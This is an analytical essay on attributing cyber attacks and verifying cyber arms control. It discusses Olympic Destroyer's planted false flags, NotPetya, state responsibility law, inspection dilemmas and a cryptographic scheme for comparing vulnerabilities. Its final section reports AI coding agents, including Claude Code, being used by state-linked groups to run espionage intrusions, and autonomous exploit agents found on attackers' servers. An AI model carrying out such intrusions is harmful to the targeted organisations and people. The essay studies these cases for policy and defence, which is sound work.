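Motive also narrows the list of suspects, but relying on it invites prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that a few local Shia activists had carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran had given the orders, even without good evidence connecting the activists to Tehran. Goel observes that identifying a proxy's sponsor is even harder than identifying the proxy. He cites the argument that for national security, knowing "who to blame" can matter more than knowing "who did it". That may be reasonable for a government deciding whether to expel diplomats, but it would be dangerous for a treaty that forbids a particular act, because the easiest country to blame is usually one that the victim already distrusts.

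### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software shut down display monitors, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled the ski lifts and gates at a nearby resort. Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer.

Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* traces the connections back from an infected hotel server, which had been communicating with a machine in Argentina. In October 2017, a Bulgarian company had sold the use of that machine to a customer who connected from Norway, but the Norwegian address belonged to a commercial service that hides its users' locations and accepts bitcoin. A related web domain had Swedish contact details, and the email address behind it led to a small network in Kazakhstan, but Kaspersky could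 trace it no further. The attackers had been most active outside Korean office hours, which might have been because of their own time zone or because they wanted to avoid notice.

The code seemed more promising, and within days researchers had used it to identify several suspects. Researchers at Cisco saw similarities to NotPetya, which had done enormous damage the year before. On 12 February the Israeli company Intezer announced links to Chinese groups. Others saw the work of Lazarus, which many researchers connect to North Korea. Microsoft reported that the code used a particular intrusion tool, then withdrew the claim. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, named no one and suggested that the odd mixture of resemblances might be a false flag.

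Kaspersky then found what looked like proof against North Korea. Most programs built with Microsoft's programming tools contain a hidden record of the tools used. The record in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched the one in Lazarus software and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection. But some of the company's researchers had doubts. North Korea's leader had sent his sister to the ceremony, and the password protecting part of the malware was "123", while Lazarus used passwords of thirty characters or more.

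Kaspersky found that the record did not match the program. The record listed tools from the 1990s, but the program contained code that only a 2010 version could have produced. Someone had copied the record from a Lazarus program. Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiping component, apparently built nearly two hours after the attack on the hotels began. The attackers had removed a built-in delay from this version, and its record was genuine. Kaspersky's explanation is that they were in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

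This removed the strongest evidence against North Korea but did not establish who was guilty. A Russian-speaking group called Sofacy had previously used the same hosting company and location-hiding service as the attackers, but thousands of other people used them too, and Kaspersky raised the possibility that someone was framing Sofacy. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the attribution "an open question".

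More than two and a half years later, on 19 October 2020, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blamed Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said the unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The United States announced charges against six of the unit's officers the same day. Russia has repeatedly denied the accusations, according to The Business Standard's *US, Britain call out Russian hacking spree, cyberattacks against Olympics*.

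The forgery was discovered only because specialists with administrative access to a victim's server examined a part of the file that few people check. A government under pressure to retaliate that weekend would have found a fingerprint that perfectly matched North Korea's.

### What a planted clue does to the odds

To measure the harm, suppose investigators of an attack have only two suspects, A and B, and consider them equally likely. The malware contains a phrase in A's language. From past cases, the investigators believe such phrases appear in 60 per cent of A's operations. They also suspect that B sometimes plants them.

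If B plants the phrase in 20 per cent of its operations, then out of 100 operations by each suspect, 60 of A's and 20 of B's would contain it. A is responsible for 60 of those 80, so finding the phrase raises the probability that A did it from 50 to 75 per cent. If B plants the phrase half the time, A is responsible for 60 out of 110, and the probability is only about 55 per cent. The same evidence therefore supports different conclusions depending on the investigators' estimate of how often B plants the phrase, which B will do its best to hide.

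Now suppose an informant provides independent intelligence that is 20 times more likely to turn up if A did it than if B did. The odds from the second case, 60 to 50, become 1,200 to 50, or 24 to 1, which is a 96 per cent probability that A did it.

| How often B plants the phrase | Probability that A did it, from the phrase alone | With the independent intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 98% |
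| 50% | 55% | 96% |
| 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 40% | 93% |

If B plants the phrase as often as A uses it naturally, finding it doesn't help investigators tell the two apart, and if B plants it more often than that, finding it should make them suspect B. The values in the right-hand column hardly change because they depend almost entirely on the intelligence, which is a good reason to fund informants before linguists.

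The calculation assumes that the intelligence is independent. If the informant believes A is guilty only because he read about the phrase in a newspaper, the investigators have counted one clue twice. The calculation also assumes that nobody else could have carried out the operation. A third country that knew about the hostility between A and B could plant the phrase to provoke a conflict between them.

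Real agencies do put numbers on their conclusions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that Unit 74455 had "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out the attacks on a list that the UK government published in October 2020, which included Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya. That is about the level in the last column, but the list does not include the evidence behind the judgement.

### NotPetya

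On 27 June 2017, a destructive program spread through Ukraine and then around the world. The attackers had hidden it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. It locked computers and demanded a ransom, so it looked like the work of criminals. But victims who paid had no realistic way to get their files back, and the British government later concluded that the program's main purpose was to disrupt.

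The Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* lists interruptions to banks, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports the security firm ESET's estimate that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. But NotPetya spread by itself, so it also reached companies that were not involved in any dispute with Russia. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018). A hospital network in Pennsylvania lost access to its heart treatment, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

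Ukraine's security services attributed the attack within weeks. The British government took half a year longer (The Moscow Times, 2018), blaming the Russian government on 15 February 2018. The White House followed within hours, and Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand within a week.

Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* reports two separate conclusions in the British announcement. Specialists at the National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was almost certainly responsible. Ministers then judged, based on that assessment and "the broader context", that the Russian government was responsible, which was a political decision to hold a state to account.

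Neither the British nor the American government published much evidence that day. RFE/RL's *U.S. Blames Russia For 'Destructive' 2017 Cyberattack, Vows 'Consequences'* (2018) describes the American statement as short but harshly worded. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the program had infected Russian computers too. This is weak evidence of innocence, since a program that spreads indiscriminately may well infect computers in the country that released it. The UK government's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* had already acknowledged the damage to Russian businesses and blamed it on the program's design.

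In July 2020 the European Union imposed sanctions on Unit 74455 over the attack. On 15 October a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six of the unit's officers, and the charges became public four days later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) names them and gives their ages. It accuses four of developing parts of NotPetya, and two of those four of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer as well. It puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion.

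By then, three years and four months after the attack, investigators had gone from infected computers to named individuals in a known military unit. No large cyber attack has received a more complete public attribution. Even so, the Department of Justice states that the six are presumed innocent unless a court finds otherwise, and no court is likely to hear the evidence because Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. The announcement accuses the officers of writing the program but does not identify who ordered its release.

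### What the law asks for

To hold a state legally responsible for a cyber operation, someone has to connect the people who carried it out to the state. The usual rules for doing this come from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of these articles as a statement of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty.

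Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state. These organs include its ministries, armed forces and intelligence services, and under Article 7 the rule holds even if they exceed their orders. If Unit 74455 released NotPetya, the release was legally an act of Russia, even though nobody outside Russia knows which general approved it. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that Article 4 applies equally when a military unit deploys an autonomous system to carry out the attack.

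Under Article 8, a private group's act counts as the state's if the group was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States over its support for the contra rebels. The United States had financed, organised and equipped the contras, and had helped to select targets and plan operations. The court held that this was not enough to make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. An international criminal tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the court rejected it as a test of state responsibility in 2007.

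If the hackers in Estmark are serving officers, Norland needs to prove only who they are and that they acted on duty. If they are a patriotic club that the intelligence service supplies with money, computers and a list of Norland's power stations, Norland probably cannot attribute the blackout to Estmark without evidence that Estmark instructed or controlled that specific attack. This gives governments a reason to use clubs. Norland could still complain about the money and the list, because the court also found that the United States had broken the law through its own support for the contras, but that is a lesser charge than causing the blackout.

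The articles do not specify how sure Norland has to be. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, but it has never ruled on who carried out a cyber attack. Malik and colleagues cite the Tallinn Manual, an influential expert study of how international law applies in cyberspace, for the view that tracing an operation to government computers is usually insufficient by itself. That seems right, since intruders can hijack a ministry's computers as easily as anyone else's, but it leaves open what evidence would suffice.

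In *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations*, Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues (2021) argue that the lack of agreed standards makes attribution more political and less credible. In the public record they examined, from 2015 to early 2020, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea accounted for 75 per cent of the operations blamed on a state. The American government and American companies made more of these accusations than anyone else, and the record included only material in English. The four countries may well be the most active attackers, but an investigator who used this record to judge how likely each suspect was at the start would be relying on evidence shaped by the interests of those who compiled the accusations.

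In practice a victim state decides for itself how much evidence it needs before blaming another state. If it responds with measures that would otherwise be illegal and has blamed the wrong country, it has broken the law itself.

### Knowing and being able to show

The cases above are hard to reconcile with the claim that attribution is unsolvable. People who make that claim usually have in mind the technical level, where a trail can end at a rented server or a false address. Rid and Buchanan reject the claim and argue that the result depends on how much skill, time and money a government puts in, which depends largely on the damage. The political scientist Jon Lindsay similarly argues that large attacks leave more evidence and draw more investigation, so the attackers who most need anonymity can rely on it least.

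Olympic Destroyer supports his point about evidence. The program collected passwords as it spread and carried them with it, along with the names of the computers it had visited. Kaspersky could reconstruct its route and identify at least three starting points by comparing copies from different networks. A single quiet intrusion would have left no such record. NotPetya supports his point about investigation. It hurt companies and hospitals in countries with powerful intelligence services, and those countries were still pursuing the case three years later.

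Researchers can study only the attacks that somebody discovered, and some, like the sabotage program fast16, may stay hidden for many years. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence they examined generally came from attackers' mistakes. They expect adversaries to keep making mistakes, but attackers who made none would not be in the sample. Lindsay's argument is also not very reassuring about small operations, which can do a lot of harm in total even if no single one justifies a three-year inquiry. A ban on every AI-run operation would cover thousands of incidents of that size.

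A more serious obstacle for a treaty is that a government may know who attacked it but be unable to show this to anyone else. Derian-Toth and colleagues describe the choice it faces. If it publishes little evidence, other countries can doubt that it has the right culprit. Publishing a lot may convince them but expose the informant or intercept that identified the attacker, and the government would lose that source for the next attack. Rid and Buchanan argue for more openness than intelligence agencies like, because outside experts can then test the evidence and other potential victims can protect themselves.

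Before the end of February 2018, unnamed American officials had told The Washington Post that Russian military spies were behind the attack on the Olympics. Kaspersky dismissed such articles as rumours that contained "no verifiable information". The officials' account matched what the British and American governments announced in 2020, so the officials may have known the answer almost from the start. But Kaspersky was right that nobody else could check it.

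Allies that share intelligence can often accept this secrecy, which helps explain how six governments blamed Russia for NotPetya within a week of one another. But a treaty that included Norland and Estmark would also include friends of both. If an ally's intercept convinced Norland's prime minister that Estmark was guilty, and the ally refused to let her share it, she would be asking those governments to take her word for it.

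## Why are limits on cyber weapons so hard to verify?

Norland started investigating only after its power went out. Governments that limit missiles agree on how many each side may have and check the number in peacetime. A similar limit on cyber weapons would let inspectors find a violation on the suspect's own computers before it did any harm, but none exists. In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) interviewed experts about the reasons, which range from the difficulty of defining a cyber weapon to the speed of technical change.

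Some of these obstacles are fundamental and would remain even with unlimited money and perfect inspectors. Others are practical, and a well-written treaty or better technology could reduce them.

### What an inspector would be looking for

Many cyber weapons depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an intruder can use. The code that uses it is called an exploit. The flaw is called a "zero-day" as long as the company that could repair it doesn't know about it.

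Governments have never agreed on what counts as a cyber weapon. *Keep Dreaming* (Burgers and Robinson, 2018) borrows a definition that covers any computer code that someone uses, or has designed, with the aim of threatening or causing harm. Under that definition, the same program can be a weapon in a military unit and a teaching aid in a university. This is a practical problem, but a treaty can still define weapons by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Chemical inspectors can check the quantity, and a factory that needs forty kilograms of an ingredient but holds forty tonnes would have to explain the excess. The amount of code on a computer reveals nothing about what the code is for.

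Inspectors would also learn little from the kind of code they found. Companies pay specialists to break into their networks with purpose-made software and find the weak points. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, conclude that finding such tools would not prove a violation. Better inspection would not solve this problem for most tools, because only their use separates attack from defence. The exception is software written for one particular attack. Stuxnet, for example, contained instructions for equipment like that at Natanz, so it could not have passed as a tool for testing an office network. But a ban on custom-made code would miss the tools that attackers mostly use. Reinhold and Reuter note that the great majority of past attacks, including those blamed on states, relied on off-the-shelf software.

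Counting fails for the simpler reason that exploits can be copied. An officer who deletes an exploit in front of inspectors may have a copy at home, so they can't confirm its destruction as they could a missile's. Reinhold and Reuter describe encrypted storage that looks like empty disk space to anyone without the password. Borghard and Lonergan argue in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018) that even an accurate count would reveal little about a state's strength, because some cyber weapons work only against one specific system, to which the attacker also needs access. A state with two hundred exploits may be weaker than one with five that give access to the right power stations. Borghard and Lonergan suggest that the skill of a state's hackers would be easier to measure, but a treaty could hardly limit skill. No improvement in inspection would make copies countable, so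 this obstacle is also one of principle.

Unlike missiles, exploits also lose their value when their owner shows them to anyone, including an inspector, because a manufacturer that hears of a flaw can repair it. *The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber* (2019) describes cyber weapons as typically single-use, because an attack almost always alerts the victim, who can then remove them. An attacker who has planted one in a foreign network can't even check that it still works without risking its discovery, so a government that wanted to declare its arsenal honestly might not know which of its weapons still worked.

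A cyber weapon can still work after the flaw it exploits is disclosed, since many organisations are slow to install repairs. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Undisclosed flaws can remain usable for much longer. Reinhold and Reuter cite a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that zero-day exploits survived for an average of 6.9 years. After a year, outsiders had discovered and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a given stockpile. AI systems now help people search for flaws, so these lifetimes may have become shorter. Secrecy is partly a practical obstacle to verification, because cryptography offers ways to compare secrets without revealing them.

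People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so Borghard and Lonergan argue that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. They find it "unfathomable" that any government would agree. The inspectors would learn where the networks were weak and could use that knowledge for the kind of attack the treaty forbade.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The problem is older than computers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that arming is expensive and that two rivals could often get the same result more cheaply by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is the fear of secret cheating. Since a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect its weapons, Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

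One explanation is that monitoring has to reveal enough for the monitoring state to catch cheating, but not so much that this state gains a large military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. If the two kinds of information are hard to separate, no level of access satisfies both conditions, and the states never reach a deal that would benefit both.

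Coe and Vaynman express this in a mathematical model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose Estmark is considering a secret attempt to build a forbidden weapon. The attempt costs 2 units and has a one-in-five chance of success, which would be worth 100 units. Estmark's expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 2, or 18 units. Norland can offer Estmark a reward of up to 60 units for complying, and will withdraw it if it discovers cheating.

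Norland notices one in ten failed attempts and learns of every successful one, because the model assumes that a new weapon becomes public knowledge at once. The chance of discovery is therefore 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.1), or 28 per cent, and Estmark expects to lose 0.28 × 60, or 16.8 units. That is less than 18, so Estmark cheats. If inspections let Norland notice half of all failed attempts, the chance of discovery would rise to 60 per cent and the expected loss to 36 units, and Estmark would comply. But if the inspectors also learned how to defeat Estmark cheaply, Norland might prefer attacking to paying, so Estmark would keep the inspectors out.

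One of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases is Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq did so because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The obstruction kept inspections from ever reassuring the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

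The trade-off looks worse for cyber weapons. An inspector can count missile launchers without learning how the guidance works, but to search a network she needs to know which machines are on it, what software they run and who has access, all of which would help an attacker. The model's assumption about new weapons also fails, since an exploit can stay secret for years. If Norland noticed successful attempts no more often than failed ones, its chance of catching Estmark in the example would fall from 28 per cent to 10 per cent, and Estmark's expected loss would fall to 6 units. Secrecy would also reduce the gain from cheating, because Estmark could not win concessions with a weapon that nobody knew about, though it could still use the weapon in a war.

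Searching a government's computers for violations would also expose its networks to the inspectors. This is a very large obstacle, but a practical one, because a method that revealed only violations would remove it. Nobody has a method that can do this across a whole government's computers.

### Weapons that look like everything else

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to explain why this trade-off is severe for some weapons and mild for others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain the difference, and they look instead at how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and at how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When the uses look alike, states need closer inspection to detect cheating. When the technology is everywhere, closer inspection exposes more secrets that have nothing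 to do with the treaty. When both are true, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", states need intrusive inspections but can't accept exposing so many secrets.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range rockets since 1970: negotiated limits, at first without inspections | Warships: negotiated limits, checked through each state's own intelligence |
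| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Limits on a technology can become easier or harder to verify as the technology changes. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched its missiles and its space rockets with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans demanded inspections, which the Soviets rejected. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Limits on satellites became harder to verify as satellites took on more tasks. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the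 Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the talks failed.

Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone. Satellites cannot photograph code, attackers and defenders learn the same skills, and a security-testing tool can be used to attack a foreign network without modification. Such tools run on the same kinds of computers found in every ministry, bank and hospital.

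Still, the theory does not rule out every agreement. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, one of which is motor vehicles, and Vaynman and Volpe stress that politics matters too. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty of a domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The dead zone also contains one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because its verification problems are so serious, but then the theory predicts only that verified limits will fail, not that all limits will. They also report that states have sometimes avoided a detection problem by banning less. For example, the Geneva Protocol covered only use in war, which was the easiest part to observe.

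### Spying on a treaty partner

A state that can't send inspectors can use its own satellites and intelligence to check compliance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring.

Borghard and Lonergan explain why satellite monitoring does not carry over to cyber weapons. A satellite can photograph a base without touching it, but to inspect a cyber unit's weapons from outside, a state would have to break into the unit's networks. The unit might be unable to tell whether the intruder was checking compliance, collecting other intelligence or preparing an attack. If it responded as if to an attack, the attempt to verify the treaty would have caused the kind of crisis the treaty was meant to prevent. A rule against interfering with verification would be absurd, because Estmark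 would have to leave Norland's hackers undisturbed in its military networks.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government regards as sponsored by the Chinese state, is a well-known recent case of an intruder whose purpose was in question. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned in a joint advisory that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The intruders mostly used valid accounts and administrative tools already on the computers, so they left little malicious software to examine.

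The agencies nevertheless concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt physical equipment, possibly in a future crisis or war. They based this partly on the group's targets, which did not fit ordinary espionage. China has denied responsibility.

When a foreign government breaks into a water company's network, it is plausible to infer that it is preparing sabotage rather than spying, because the company holds few secrets it would want. The intentions of a state checking compliance with a cyber treaty would be harder to infer, because it would have to enter military networks, which both spies and saboteurs have good reason to enter.

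*Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) recommends steps that need no verification. The model is a 1975 agreement in which European and North American states promised 21 days' notice of any military exercise near a border that involved more than 25,000 troops. Cyber forces can prepare an attack with few visible signs, so the closest equivalents are hotlines and exchanges of information. In 2013, the United States and Russia designated an existing hotline for cyber incidents. Barack Obama used it during the 2016 election campaign to tell Vladimir Putin that the laws of armed conflict applied in cyberspace. Borghard and Lonergan call the effect of his message uncertain.

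### The case for giving up

Burgers and Robinson think cyber arms control is not worth pursuing. Anyone with a computer and an internet connection can develop a cyber weapon, and no country that wants to take part in the world economy will give up computers or the internet. A government that restricted its own developers would drive them abroad, lose the revenue and remain open to attack from elsewhere. An agreement among many governments would help only if they could not easily cheat, and Burgers and Robinson expect they could. They also point out that only people in the cyber security and cyber arms industries have the expertise to examine a suspected weapon.

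In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Opponents of the restriction published the complete code of one encryption program as a book, which anyone abroad could scan and turn back into software. Someone else printed encryption code on a T-shirt.

Governments tried again with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that share information about sales of sensitive goods and apply export controls at home. Reinhold and Reuter write that in 2013 its members extended these controls to "intrusion software", which is designed to evade detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then extract data or change how the system behaves. Critics warned that strict enforcement could obstruct legitimate research, which often involves sending an exploit across a border to someone who can fix the flaw. In 2017 the members added exemptions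 for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

These controls can make it harder for a company to sell hacking tools to a foreign police force. But they are not legally binding, China is not a member, and each government licenses its own exporters. More importantly for a treaty, they cover only exports, so they don't apply to a military unit that writes its own exploits and keeps them.

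Burgers and Robinson are right to be pessimistic about limits on developing and owning cyber weapons, but their pessimism is less convincing for limits on use. A treaty could hold an army responsible for shutting down a hospital without controlling who owns a laptop. Burgers and Robinson called the origin of cyber attacks "hard or impossible" to determine, but two years later American prosecutors named six Russian officers over the NotPetya attack. They also argue that the public is numb to the danger because cyber weapons have caused no trauma comparable to poison gas in the First World War. That was a fair description of 2018, but a season of severe attacks could change it.

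### Banning acts instead of tools

Helene Pleil, one of the three researchers behind the interview study, also concluded that controls on the weapons themselves would not work. Her institution, ESMT Berlin, quotes her as saying that "the focus must be on banning certain actions" instead, because the experts saw no chance for such intrusive verification.

Investigators could check a ban on attacking hospitals without defining a weapon, counting weapons or opening a military network, because the evidence is in the hospital, which has every reason to let them in. The ban would also still apply as technology changes, since it does not depend on how the attacker got in. But Norland would again have to wait for the damage and then try to trace it. Changing the wording of the ban also would not make governments want a treaty. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* reports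 that the study found a lack of political will, because states are still discovering what cyber tools can do for them.

Under a stricter version, states could promise to stay out of certain foreign networks, such as those that control power and water, whatever their reason for entering. If the American account of Volt Typhoon is right, the group's sponsor would have broken such a promise with the first intrusion, years before any sabotage. The victim would have to show who was in the network, but not what they planned to do. But governments would also have to give up spying on those networks, and someone would still have to notice the intruders.

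### What outsiders could measure

Reinhold and Reuter look for things that inspectors could measure without searching anyone's computers. They identify four methods in older treaties: checking locations, counting items, tracing trade, and comparing a measurement with an agreed threshold. They consider thresholds the most suitable for cyberspace.

Inspectors could measure a facility's electricity use, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and maintenance staff. These measurements would make it difficult for a state to hide the construction of a large cyber centre. The security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity as supporting evidence in its 2013 report on a Chinese army hacking unit. But electricity use doesn't show whether a building houses a cyber unit or a tax office. Reinhold and Reuter also warn that a fixed limit on electricity would allow more computing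 every few years as machines improved.

Closer monitoring would record metadata where a military network meets the internet. Metadata include the addresses of sender and recipient, the time, and the amount of data, but not the content of messages. To protect secrets, the parties could shorten the addresses so that they identify a network but not an individual machine. They could also link the entries cryptographically, so that altering one would invalidate all later ones.

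To recognise an exploit, inspectors would have to read the contents of network traffic, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Even then, they could directly recognise only known exploits. If they kept records of the traffic for years, they might identify a zero-day attack after somebody discovered the flaw it used. They would still miss an officer working from a rented flat on a home connection, because they would be monitoring only the networks his government had declared.

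### Comparing secrets without revealing them

A treaty could also try to shrink cyber arsenals, even though nobody can inspect them. *The State of Cyber Arms Control* (Schulze, 2020) proposes an international version of the process some governments use to decide whether to keep a vulnerability secret or report it for repair. Governments would be reluctant to discuss their vulnerabilities with each other, because doing so would reveal them.

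*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that avoids this problem for vulnerabilities that more than one state has found. A flaw that a rival already knows about is less reliable as a weapon and still a danger at home, so a state holding it has a reason to get it repaired.

Suppose Norland, Estmark and a third country, Sundia, take part. Norland knows of a flaw in a mail program and another in a router. Estmark knows of the same router flaw and of one in a power station's control system. Sundia knows only of a flaw in a phone.

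1. Each country describes its flaws in a standard form that gives the product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function in the code. Norland and Estmark should produce identical descriptions of the router flaw.
2. Each country puts its descriptions through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. Identical descriptions produce identical strings, and nobody can calculate the description from the string.
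3. The countries agree on a number of entries, say three each, and fill the empty places with random strings. Norland and Estmark add one and Sundia adds two, so nobody can see how many real flaws another country has.
4. For every entry, the country supplies two secret code words, one that means "match" and one that means "no match".
5. The countries' computers compare all nine strings through secure multi-party computation, a method of calculating a joint result without any party seeing the others' data. The result is one code word for each entry.

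All three countries see the nine code words, but each can interpret only its own. Norland and Estmark each learn that another country has the router flaw, but not which one. Sundia learns that no other country in the group has its phone flaw. Neither Norland nor Sundia learns that Estmark has a way into power stations. If Norland now reports the router flaw to the manufacturer, the repair takes the weapon away from both Norland and Estmark.

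The secret calculation is needed because hashing alone offers poor protection. Reinhold and colleagues first built a prototype that gave every participant a copy of all the strings. A participant could have secretly hashed descriptions of every plausible flaw and looked for matches. The new version is slower, but they estimated from a test calculation that it would take about half an hour for five states with up to 500 entries each, and about eight hours for fifteen states with 1,000 entries each.

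Even a perfectly secure comparison could not show that a state was keeping to a limit. Estmark could leave out its best exploits, or enter only random strings, and nobody would know. A match does not oblige anyone to report the flaw. The system also misses a match if two experts describe the same flaw differently. Reinhold and colleagues accept such misses because a false match could persuade a state to give up an exploit that nobody else had. They leave to future research whether experts would write matching descriptions.

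A dishonest state could also enter a guess at a flaw it suspects a rival holds and see whether it matches. Reinhold and colleagues discuss this trick for the prototype. The later design does not seem to prevent it, although the limit on entries would restrict it. Finally, an exploit that only one state has discovered never produces a match, so Estmark would keep its way into power stations, and Norland's engineers would have no reason to look for it.

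## What changes when AI agents carry out the attack?

The investigators who traced NotPetya had to establish who released it. Under a ban on AI-run attacks, they would also have had to show that an AI agent carried out the attack rather than a team of officers. Before 2025 there were hardly any real cases of attacks run by AI agents. Most of the many cases since then involved stealing information, which a ban limited to disruption and destruction would not cover, but they still show how investigators discover that an agent was at work and whose it was.

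### Customers of the developer

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published on 13 November 2025, describes the espionage campaign behind it. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies.

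Anthropic could discover what the AI had done without tracing rented servers, because the attackers' instructions passed through its own machines. But nobody else had those records, and the company published none of the usual indicators of compromise. Critics complained that they could not check the Chinese connection or the AI's share of the work. Anthropic may well be right about both, but its readers had to trust it, much as they would have to trust a government that cites secret intelligence.

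The figure of 80 to 90 per cent would also be hard to use as evidence in a treaty dispute. It describes how much of the work the AI did, but by Anthropic's account people still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. A treaty that only required people to authorise each attack might not prohibit what GTG-1002 did.

### Files on an open server

Much of the public evidence about other AI-run operations comes from attackers who failed to secure their own files. The technology news site Tom's Hardware (2026) describes a campaign against Taiwan's government that became public on 12 August 2026. The Israeli security firm Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files from the attackers' system. Over four days in early July, up to eight agents working in parallel mapped 21 government systems. The attackers compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel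 records, then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

The files are good evidence that agents did the work. It is much less certain who deployed them, because the attackers built their system from two agent programs that anyone can download. Journalists have reported suspected links to China, but these are weak evidence that the Chinese government ordered the operation.

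Google's threat researchers reported a similar find on 16 November 2026. They discovered a system called exploit_agent on an unsecured server. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes their report as saying that the system could find and exploit software flaws "without a human in the loop". The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name the operator or the victims, and NDTV notes that Google did not explicitly establish that exploit_agent had stolen the data.

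The main clue to the operator's identity was the Russian comments and technical notes in the configuration files. Realitatea's *Google* (2026), a Romanian news report, rightly adds that these prove neither that the Russian state directed the attack nor that the attackers live in Russia. Interfax-Ukraine's *Російські хакери здійснили першу повністю автоматизовану кібератаку за допомогою ШІ* is less careful, with "Russian hackers" in its headline but "Russian-speaking hackers" in its first sentence. Language was always an easy clue to plant, and AI makes it easier because a model will write comments in whatever language the operator asks for.

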